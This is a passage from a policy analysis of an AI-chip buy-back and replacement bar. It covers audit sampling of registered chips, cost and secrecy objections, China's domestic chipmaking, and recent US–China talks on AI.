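The bar on replacement purchases should cover a participant's parent company and all its subsidiaries, in every country, and it should include rented computing. American companies already run many data centres abroad, so they could easily shift purchases there if the bar applied only in the United States. The bar should still allow purchases that a company had firmly ordered before the announcement. As the earlier example showed, blocking those orders would mostly send the chips to foreign buyers, unless factories also made fewer.

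Audits of the remaining chips needn't be large. If a fraction x of an owner's registered chips is missing and inspectors check n at random, their chance of finding at least one missing is 1 − (1 − x)ⁿ. Suppose an owner with 100,000 chips has secretly sold 1,000 of them. Checking 300 serial numbers would expose this about 95% of the time, and an owner with a million chips would need a sample of nearly the same size if the same 1% were missing.

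Random checks can't find chips that an owner never registered. To find those, inspectors would compare the register with manufacturers' sales records and each site's electricity use. Some countries may soon collect such data anyway. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

### Objections

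These terms would raise the price. An owner who can replace a chip will sell it for roughly the price of a new one, but an owner who can't will also want compensation for lost profit. At the December 2025 rental price of $2.10 an hour, an H100 that is busy 60% of the time brings in about $11,000 a year before running costs. Over four years that comes to $44,000, compared with a purchase price of $31,000. The earlier estimate of $35 billion for 1.1 million chips may therefore be too low.

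The government could probably find the money. The Brussels Times reports that the largest data-centre companies have issued more than $350 billion in bonds this year. But $35 billion buys only about a month's delay if factories keep expanding, so cost is a strong objection unless the scheme also limits production.

Companies and armed forces would worry about secrecy, and the draft treaty acknowledges that verification could leak sensitive information. Limiting only the number of chips requires less access than limiting their use, because inspectors can count machines and read electricity meters without seeing models or customer data. Military sites are harder to cover, because if a government exempts them, rivals will suspect it of moving chips there, and if it includes them, it has to admit foreign inspectors to secret facilities.

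Governments may also resent American rules for data centres on their own territory. The November rule already has this problem, since BIS can require a data centre abroad to get a licence when its customers change. The United States can enforce such rules because data centre operators want its chips, but this leverage weakens once they have another supplier. The draft treaty would offer countries security and access to computing for permitted uses, with sanctions as a fallback. A share of the buy-back money could also encourage them to cooperate.

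The hardest objection to answer is that restrictions encourage China to make its own chips. Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s because they were trying to build up domestic supply. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* had earlier cited reports of orders for more than 2 million of them, so demand may have fallen or the orders may never have become purchases. Nvidia long argued that selling to China would keep the country dependent on American chips. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* replies that China already depends on them and is still investing heavily in its own industry.

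The effect of strict controls depends on whether they cause the fast growth in Chinese chipmaking or it would happen anyway. If they cause it, Rhodium's figures imply that they don't reduce China's computing by 2030, because China has 20 units with strict controls and fast growth, the same as with loose controls and slow growth. If fast growth would happen anyway, strict controls reduce China's computing from 33 units to 20. AI Frontiers suggests exporting only chips about as good as China's own, to maintain the American advantage rather than maximise it. That might weaken China's incentive to build factories, but it would add to China's computing in the meantime.

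### Talks between the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments are talking about AI, though apparently not about limits on chips or training. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describes their agreement in September to set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The next exchange was due in November, but by early December neither side seemed to have announced that it had taken place.

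Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. No written statement from the meeting includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

Trump also said that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would oppose rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports these remarks and Bessent's view that the United States "must stay ahead". An incident channel might eventually help inspectors from the two countries work together. A joint cut in computing would require both governments to give up computing power, which each has so far been trying to increase.
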